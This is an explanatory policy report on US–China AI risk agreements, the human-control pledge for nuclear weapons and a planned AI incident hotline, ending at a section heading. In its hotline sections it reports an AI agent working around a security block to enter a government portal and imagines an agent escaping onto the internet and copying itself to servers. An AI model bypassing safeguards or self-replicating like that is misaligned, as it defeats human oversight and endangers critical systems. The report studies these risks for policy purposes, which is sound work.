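# Proposed near-term US–China agreements on AI risk and their feasibility

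## What the two governments have agreed so far, and how to judge a proposal

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival. Both face dangers that neither can prevent alone. A terrorist group could use a powerful model to attack banks or design a pathogen, a military system could misread a crisis, and people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or stop an advanced AI system (known as loss of control). The two governments have discussed such dangers on and off since 2023, and analysts in both countries have proposed a few modest agreements: a wider promise of human control over weapons, a direct line for warnings about AI incidents, exchanges between the bodies that test AI models, and statements on biological weapons and on loss of control. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up parts of this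 list in 2026, mostly in outline.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first government talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and produced no agreement, because the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese wanted to discuss US export controls on chips. In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates this pledge as the main advance in a series of talks whose other results were modest. Little followed the pledge, and when Trump returned to office two months later, his administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks.

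That changed in spring 2026, when the US company Anthropic withheld its new AI model Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding security holes in software. The model alarmed officials in both capitals, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Just before the trip, a senior US official told reporters that the White House wanted some channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take.

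Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and what the two sides agreed on AI came out piecemeal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke first, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. Trump sounded less sure, saying in a Fox News interview that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to set them up while competing (reproduced in the newsletter Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

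The official documents contained even less about AI. The White House's May 17 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef, but does not mention AI. AI is also missing from the list of fields for wider exchange that China's foreign minister gave reporters on May 15, according to Xinhua's *Wang Yi Briefs Media on China-US Heads-of-State Meeting and Its Consensus*. Confirmation came only on May 19, when Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, agenda or lead agency for the dialogue and does not mention a protocol. The White House had still not formally announced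 the dialogue at that point. The firm result of the Beijing meeting on AI was therefore an agreement to talk, and Bessent's protocol was a statement of American intent.

Even that limited step divided opinion in Washington, though not along party lines. Among the senators Semafor asked, the Republican James Lankford backed the talks, the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them but wanted details, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal expected them to lead to theft of intellectual property. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing worried about American firms building powerful tools for cyberattack, denying China access to them and leaving Chinese networks exposed. If Lee is right, China had its own reason to want rules on misuse.

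The two governments held their first exchange on AI in September, during trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and, in principle, an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI incident. The US calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Chinese documents, the name is the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

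Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for about an hour. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

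### What each kind of document binds a government to

Some of these results are based on a television interview and others on a published list, so the form of an agreement matters almost as much as its subject. Diplomats can choose from roughly five forms.

The weakest is the readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. It need not match the other side's, as Beijing showed. It isn't binding, so a government that later contradicts its own readout suffers only some embarrassment.

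Parallel declarations go a step further. Each government publicly commits to similar conduct in its own statement, but the two sign no common text, so either can withdraw without breaking an agreement with the other.

In a joint statement, the two sides agree on one text, so neither can later say that it meant something else. The commitment is still political, and no court could enforce it. In a recent example, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. Putin said that it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

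A memorandum of understanding is usually a signed document between ministries or armed forces that sets out who notifies whom, about what and how. Most create no duty under international law, although that depends on the wording. They are useful in practice because they give officials instructions to follow. The American and Chinese defense ministries signed two in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude another, on crisis communication and prevention.

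Normally, only a treaty legally binds a state, but it is also the most politically difficult kind of agreement to make. Two-thirds of the US Senate must consent to a treaty, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify it. A treaty can be binding without providing for inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking that its members comply.

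In practice, the weaker forms of agreement are hard to tell apart. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls the human-control pledge a joint statement, but the two governments published it in separate readouts of the Lima meeting and signed nothing. It was still a stronger commitment than an ordinary readout because officials had negotiated the sentence beforehand.

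Most of the proposals on the analysts' list would use one of the weaker forms, and most are confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as notifications or visits, that lower the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting anyone's forces. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce large military maneuvers in advance. This made neighbors less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion, without requiring any country to cut its troops.

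The talks also differ in who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as those in Geneva. In Track 1.5 talks, officials, often acting in a private capacity, meet outside experts to try out ideas without committing their governments. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have worked together in this way since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Some groups also draft joint recommendations to both governments. The American and Chinese members of a digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), a New York nonprofit, did so in NCUSCR's *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

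Track 2 talks between experts continued while the official talks lapsed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant's account, describes sessions in which the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". Chinese participants had in mind chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans had in mind catastrophic misuse and loss of control. This suggests that Track 2 can help the two sides discover such differences before a summit, where they would do more damage. But experts cannot commit a government to anything, and Sullivan, who values these exchanges, sees no substitute for direct talks between officials.

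### Why analysts look for small steps first

Cold War arms control relied on counting. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors could later visit them. Sullivan argues that AI offers nothing comparable, because instruments can detect missiles and warheads but nobody knows how to count algorithms, and an inspector who had one might still not discover everything it can do. The second difficulty is dual use. The line between a nuclear power station and a bomb is fairly clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience policing it. But the same AI model may speed up medical research and help someone plan an attack, so restricting the dangerous use easily restricts the useful one too.

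According to Geopolitechs, real verification of AI models would require access to their training data, code and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine how it behaves. Some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and Beijing would probably not accept inspections this deep. American companies guard their weights too. A far-reaching treaty would therefore need checks that neither country is likely to accept, and without them each would suspect the other of cheating.

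Analysts in both countries recommend starting with limited, practical steps, though for somewhat different reasons. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wants to protect the American lead. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer rejects both a grand bargain and any trade of chips for safety promises, and favors narrow talks on extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more concerned with the distrust between the two countries. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun advises the two governments to build on the principles they already share in military matters and seek practical cooperation in less sensitive fields.

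Skeptics in each country doubt even this. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, warned in the Los Angeles Times article that Washington must be realistic about such diplomacy and keep its own interests in view. Many in Washington came to regret earlier deals on trade and cybersecurity, according to the article. Geopolitechs reports that some observers in China suspect the United States of proposing guardrails when its lead is slim and turning to pressure when its lead is large. They also believe that Congress or the next president could undo whatever Beijing signs. Keeping the steps small limits what each side could lose if its suspicions prove correct, though it does not refute them.

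### Five questions for every proposal

Even small steps differ a great deal in their drawbacks and in what they would achieve. The following sections apply the same five questions to each one.

1. Do both governments already say something close to it? If they do, negotiators have mainly wording to settle.
2. Can it be kept without inspecting the other side? A promise that works only under inspection runs into the difficulties just described.
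3. Does each side have an agency to carry it out? A hotline needs someone to answer it, with the authority to act on what they hear.
4. What secrets or capability would it cost? Testers who compare methods may reveal what their models can do, or how to get around a safeguard.
5. What would it change in a real crisis? Some agreements would alter what officials know or do in the first hours. Others would alter nothing.

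The two governments were close in substance on the human-control pledge from the start. As Sullivan remarks, it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favor of giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Yet the pledge, a single sentence, took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar language in international bodies. An agreement is possible when the answer to the first question is "yes", but it can still take a long time to negotiate.

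The pledge does well on the next three. Neither country can look inside the other's nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. But leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the launch decision in human hands, so the pledge does not depend on detecting violations. It needs no new agency, because both sides already have a chain of command. Both militaries also give up almost nothing, since they remain free to use AI for early warning or planning, where Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic.

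The pledge is weakest in a crisis. Suppose an AI tool in one country's warning system reported missiles that did not exist. Under the pledge, a person rather than a program would decide whether to fire back, but nothing in it would ensure that this person knew how much the alarm depended on AI or had anyone to call. Sullivan defends the pledge as "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two rivals could agree on something about AI. That benefit may be real, but eighteen months passed between Lima and the agreement in Beijing to start talking again, and a frightening new model did more to bring about that agreement than the precedent did.

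## Extending the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons

In their pledge of November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the readout's next sentence, the two leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is looser wording that doesn't rule out anything specific.

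The pledge covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, the moment when a leader orders a launch or decides against one. Much of what shapes that decision happens earlier, and AI can be used in all of it. Satellites and radars watch for launches, and software separates real missiles from noise. Planners match weapons to targets. Staff summarize what the other side seems to be doing and draw up options for the leader. Communications networks carry the alarm up the chain of command and the order back down. A state could automate every one of these steps, leave a person to approve the result, and still comply with the pledge.

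The two governments did not define "human control" or specify who the human must be, how much time that person must have to think, or what evidence they must be able to see.

### More than a year for one sentence

Sullivan presented the pledge to reporters the same day, calling it the first such statement by the two countries and noting that they had not had one a year earlier, at the Biden–Xi summit in Woodside, California (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). One reporter recalled that China had just refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese. In his later essay, he writes that China hesitated partly out of general wariness and partly because nuclear talks with Washington would have opened a visible gap between China and Russia. These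 reasons do not explain why China eventually agreed.

Sullivan told the reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on anything in either field. The pledge took more than a year to reach even though neither side planned to break it, so an agreement that changes what soldiers do could take longer. But the first agreement may have been the hardest because nothing came before it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University regards it as a valuable precedent and as evidence that national security concerns need not prevent the two countries from agreeing on matters of survival.

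Sullivan also admitted he had no assurance that Trump would stand by the pledge. Two years later, Trump's Treasury secretary described something broader than the pledge.

### Covering more than the final decision

Many of the detailed proposals come from the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposes a way to decide which military AI dangers to tackle first. Three other members of the dialogue respond: Xiao, Sun Chenghao and Colin Kahl, who headed Pentagon policy under Biden. In Sisson's scheme, a crisis begins either with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use AI in a provocative or dangerous way. The two governments could rank these causes by risk, by the number of scenarios in which each might lead to a crisis, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. Sisson admits that there is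 no basis for preferring any of these methods.

Software that advises commanders is among the most mature military uses of AI, and American forces already use it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the US military reportedly relied on a system called Maven in the war against Iran to bring targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

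The most direct extension would therefore cover warning and decision-support systems. A total ban on AI in these systems has little support, partly because AI could make them safer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that AI could make early warning more accurate, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks, so that an enemy would have less hope of a successful surprise first strike. Sun wants the two sides to break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risk in each, and then look for red lines that both can accept. The result might be a short list of permitted and prohibited uses. For example, AI could be allowed to filter sensor noise but not to raise the alert level by itself.

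In the Brookings article, Sun distinguishes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless a person stops it, and with a human "out of the loop", it acts alone. Sun would accept either of the first two for nuclear command and control, and would let some surveillance and logistics systems move gradually toward the third. But the first two differ greatly. In a crisis that lasts minutes, a system with a human "on the loop" could act before the person responsible had finished reading. Negotiators taking up this idea would do better to insist on prior approval for anything that alerts, aims or releases a nuclear weapon.

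Such a list would need no inspectors if it stayed general, but a more precise list would reveal more. If a country described exactly where its warning network uses AI, it would also show others where to attack the network.

Kahl proposes to address that danger by adding to the Lima sentence a promise "not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control, and communications". This would extend the pledge from what each country does with its own weapons to what it does to the other's. The case for it is strong because a leader whose warning satellites stop working in a crisis may conclude that an attack has begun, and may decide to fire before losing the ability to do so.

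A ban on AI-enabled interference would be hard to apply, however, because a victim could rarely tell whether the intruder had used AI. An attack without AI would also do the same harm, so a ban on all interference would make more sense. Espionage complicates either ban, since intelligence services want to read the other side's military networks, and software planted to read a network can often disrupt it too. Sun also points out that some satellite communications carry both conventional and nuclear traffic. Each side might therefore have to leave alone systems that it would want to disable in a conventional war, which is a real military disadvantage. This extension would probably do more than any other to calm a crisis, and for the same reason it will be among the hardest to obtain.

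Other proposals would extend the pledge to conventional weapons. Sun suggests covering "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential" and initially leaving the definition to Track 2 talks. Many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming, and often could not tell whether a rule limited to nuclear weapons applied. Kahl wants both countries to require "affirmative human authorization for any weapons employment" when their aircraft intercept each other or their ships shadow each other in peacetime. This would cover a drone firing on a patrol plane by mistake, which is more likely than an unauthorized missile strike. Neither country would give up much by agreeing, since neither wants a machine to start a war on its behalf.

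### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi appear to have taken up the conventional extension in November 2026, but it is hard to say in what form. The American version comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the day after the meeting, and AsiaOne reports that he described it in three ways. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's name for AI, and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

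These are three different commitments. The first would cover every military decision that AI makes, down to a supply drone's choice of route. The last would cover only the start of a large operation, so once a commander had ordered the attack, the weapons could pick their targets without human input. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima pledge, because it includes a duty officer who only receives a notification.

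The Chinese readout contains none of this. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control, as Xinhua reports it, does not mention armed forces, and he could equally have meant civilian systems that escape their developers' control. Perhaps the two leaders did discuss military operations and Beijing preferred more general wording, or perhaps Bessent described a general remark as an agreement.

More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government appears to have issued a joint text or said what "major" means. A missile strike on an air base would surely count, but a swarm of drones sent to follow an aircraft carrier or a cyberattack that shuts down a port might not. The two sides could define the term by the number of weapons, the kind of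 target or the rank of the officer who must approve, and each definition would leave different operations outside the rule.

The Shenzhen understanding is thus wider than the Lima pledge but much less solid. Officials settled the one-sentence Lima pledge in advance in 2024, and both governments published it. The military part of the 2026 understanding rests on the words of Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not command any forces. The leaders will have an early chance at the Miami summit to put Bessent's third version into both readouts. This would take only one sentence, and Xi has already endorsed the broader principle.

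Even if the two countries adopted the same wording, they would still need to define its terms. Kahl proposes that they agree on what counts as a dangerous AI-enabled military action and distinguish deliberate disruption of a system from accidental or unauthorized disruption. He also wants them to exchange their principles for testing military AI and their methods of documenting it, but not the code. For human control, the main terms to define would be those missing from the Lima text: who decides, what information they have, how much time they get, and what power they have to refuse. Each military could then base operating rules on these definitions, such as a requirement that any AI-written warning list the sensors behind it.

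This work is more useful than a summit declaration to the people who write manuals. It belongs with the two defense ministries, which have already agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The main obstacle is secrecy. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence may expose weak points, or seem to, and that this fear can keep one or both sides from negotiating.

### Whether a human in the decision is enough

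A hypothetical case shows why the definitions matter. A satellite system misidentifies sunlight on high clouds as the exhaust of four missiles, apparently fired from a submarine near the coast and ten minutes from their targets. Within two minutes, an AI tool has combined the alert with two accurate reports that the rival country has moved a submarine and canceled leave for its missile troops, both because of a harmless exercise. The tool generates a paragraph that describes an attack as probable, with 92 percent confidence, and lists three responses, including a limited nuclear strike.

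The duty officer reads the paragraph in the fourth minute and passes it on, with no time to open the underlying data. By the seventh minute, the leader is on a call with five advisers who have all read the same paragraph. In the eighth, the leader approves one of the three responses.

If the leader chooses the nuclear strike, the country will have started a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the human-control pledge, because a person made the decision. The evidence for an attack came from one faulty sensor and two irrelevant facts, but a single confidence figure made it look like three reports in agreement. Five advisers added no protection because none of them had a separate source.

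Something similar began on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. *Out of the Loop Again* recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put it down to computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. Petrov had reason to doubt the system that raised the alarm, whereas the officer in the invented case has the same job but receives a finished conclusion. AI would not necessarily make things worse, since a tool trained on past false alarms might have recognized the glare. Its effect depends on what it shows the officer. If a rule required the tool to mark which reports are independent and offer the best innocent explanation, the officer would have something to question in the fourth minute.

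Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers defer to AI by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Among the trials in which the AI was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for skill and background.

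If anything, the cadets were stubborn, and both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Such mistakes can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian. The results are less reassuring about nuclear warning, because they cover only rounds in which participants could check the answer by looking. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was hidden. An officer with an AI summary and no time to open the data is in a position more like that of participants in the harder rounds. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, so an undeserved reputation for reliability could mislead even careful officers.

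The quality of the advice matters as much as the readiness to take it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

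In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 escalated far more often under time pressure, crossing the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

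A missile warning always comes with a deadline, so this last result is directly relevant to the ten-minute case. The absence of concessions is also relevant, because a tool that never recommends backing down may give a leader a poor list of options. But the games do not predict how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. Payne's models played leaders with territory and reputations to defend, which may have encouraged aggression. The samples are so small that a single game shifts a model's rate by about seven percentage points. All three models date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

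A larger test found much less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to advise a government in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and threatening to use them between 8 and 22 percent of the time. The models answered one question as advisers instead of fighting a rival over many turns, as in Payne's games. This probably explains part of the difference in results, and the advisory role is closer to how a military would use the models.

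The models' main weakness was inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model's recommendations were for a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear course in others. An official who asked only once would get a firm answer and not know that asking again might have produced a different one.

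The language a model reasons in can change its advice on using nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. In the scenario where the nuclear power was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English, and in 37 percent when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended launch in most runs regardless of the language. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because some models refuse direct questions about nuclear strikes, so the rates mean little outside the experiment. The effect of language is still a warning for the US and Chinese militaries, which work in different languages, though Touchent did not test Chinese.

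### A promise that nobody can check

Critics can fairly object that the pledge, extended or not, requires states to give up nothing and that nobody can verify it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues, which suggests how easy the pledge is to make. Even full access to the other side's systems would not solve the verification problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If two states signed an arms control agreement and then let their own models guide their decisions, neither could be sure what those models would do.

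Sun raises a related difficulty from the Chinese side. In many systems that nominally keep a human in or on the loop, the person's role shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". A government could therefore promise human control sincerely and still lack meaningful control in practice. Sun argues that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it, which is a higher standard than either government has accepted.

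The best defense of the pledge is that it can change each military's own practices. A public commitment by the head of state gives officers a reason to revise manuals, exercises and purchasing rules. Officers who buy warning software could reject products that don't show their sources. Instructors could run false-alarm exercises in which the AI summary is wrong, and others in which it is right but staff are tempted to ignore it. These changes don't require trust in the other side, because each country reduces its own risk of starting a war by mistake.

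Some evidence suggests that training helps. West Point cadets, who study AI at the academy, followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets were also better at recognizing the aircraft in practice rounds, but the gap in following bad advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for that. They caution that they cannot prove the training caused the difference, and the cadets are far junior to the officers who would handle a nuclear alarm. Kahn and colleagues also warn that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault. This supports the case for putting the pledge into doctrine, where such instructions originate.

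Broadening the pledge in Miami would help an officer four minutes into a nuclear alert only if it led his own service to change what appears on his screen.

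## A dedicated channel for AI incidents

A leader who must decide whether an attack is real may need to ask the other government what is happening. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would provide a way to do that, unlike the human-control pledge. While a pledge can be a single sentence, a working channel needs staff, equipment and rules, and neither government has published any rules so far.

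### From an article to an agreement

The model for a dedicated AI incident channel is the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington still sent messages home by telegraph, and its ambassador could only hope that the messenger would not stop on the way. People call the direct line the red telephone, but it carried encrypted text, as Chen (2026) points out in the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*.

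Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, tells the ambassador's story to argue for an AI hotline. The article was published on Lawfare less than three weeks after the Geneva talks. The proposed line would cover both civilian and military systems. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington tells Beijing that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China discovers that a civilian AI system in a third country is amassing resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers may have only minutes to act together. Ruhl's proposal builds on earlier work by a US commission on AI and national security, which had suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement about encounters at sea.

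Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before the Beijing summit of May 2026, but Bessent made the first concrete offer on September 20, to Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Under the proposal, each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. A Chinese negotiator confirmed only that AI had come up. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had already agreed to a hotline or "incident line", according to Phoenix's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), but Beijing had not confirmed this.

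*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on September 25 that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night, at the end of Xi's visit, and China released its text the next day. As quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both documents announce "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and the sentences differ mainly in that one has "SI" where the other has "AI". Officials had evidently agreed on the wording together. The documents confirmed the account Bessent had given on television five days before China released its text.

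Some Chinese commentary traces the agreement to a near miss. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a September 18 CNN story about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to study the ship, which led to a report that it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu points out how close the dates are, but neither government has linked the two events, and officials were discussing a channel months before CNN's story. Had the boarding gone ahead, Washington would have needed to explain very quickly that it had acted on a software error, and a dedicated channel might serve that purpose.

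### What the governments have not said

The published commitment is one sentence long. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one. Bessent, who leads the American side, has said that notice should be swift but has given no deadline. Huxiu noted in September that no Chinese agency had come forward to take the calls.

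It is unclear whether the line exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in Chen's report of October 5 that he understood it was already running. But in a speech on November 10, Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent is closer to the matter, so Rudd was probably premature or referring to informal contacts between officials.

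The Shenzhen summit did not clarify any of this. Trump told NBC on November 19 that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The trade agreements from the same series of meetings are further along. On the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on November 13 and would soon convene a group on agriculture (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Both governments evidently publicize progress when they make it, so their silence about the channel suggests that little of it is in place.

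### How a warning would travel

Suppose that late on a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday afternoon in Beijing, an AI agent that an American company is testing gets onto the internet and starts copying itself to rented servers. Some of the servers belong to a Chinese cloud provider that also runs a large port's scheduling system.

A company has to notice an incident before anyone can report it over a hotline, and noticing can take far longer than all the steps that follow. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data in Australia ran into a security block, worked out a way around it and entered a government data portal. Chen reports that OpenAI discovered this only during a review in August and informed the Australians by email on September 10.

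The company must then tell its own government, and someone there must decide to tell the rival government. In the hypothetical case, the company's lawyers worry about liability, intelligence officers worry about revealing how they track servers in China, and nobody wants to disturb the president over a false alarm. These are all reasonable grounds for delay. The two governments could shorten this stage by deciding in advance which official may send a first alert without asking for approval.

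A useful first message over the channel would give the time the incident began, the kind of system, the network addresses involved, what the sender is doing about it, and what the sender wants the receiver to do. It should also say which details are still guesses. A message that said only "we have an AI problem affecting your networks" would cause alarm without helping anyone respond, but the receiver might learn how to repeat the agent's methods from a full description of them.

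The duty officer in Beijing needs to know the message is real. A criminal group or a third country could forge a warning to cause panic or to persuade China to disconnect its own port, and AI has made voices and documents easier to fake. Encrypted text on a dedicated link is harder to fake than a telephone call. The officer could also confirm the message by a second route, if Washington has someone available to answer on weekends.

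Translation can change the meaning of a warning. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials may read an American "safety incident" as a security incident, which sounds closer to an attack. On the 1963 hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union each wrote in their own language, and the receiving side translated. For AI incidents, a form with numbered fields, agreed in both languages beforehand, would prevent some misunderstandings.

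Beijing then has to acknowledge the warning, but an acknowledgement may mean very little. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew confirmed by radio that they had received the requests to return it and then ignored them, according to the defense publication War on the Rocks. The sender needs to know whether engineers are working on the problem after the warning is received.

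Finally, someone must contain the agent. The cloud provider could block the addresses and preserve its logs, and both sides could send updates until the agent stops spreading. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. If Beijing's experts saw an American program spreading through a Chinese port and had only one short message to explain it, they could easily take the message for a cover story.

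### The record of the existing lines

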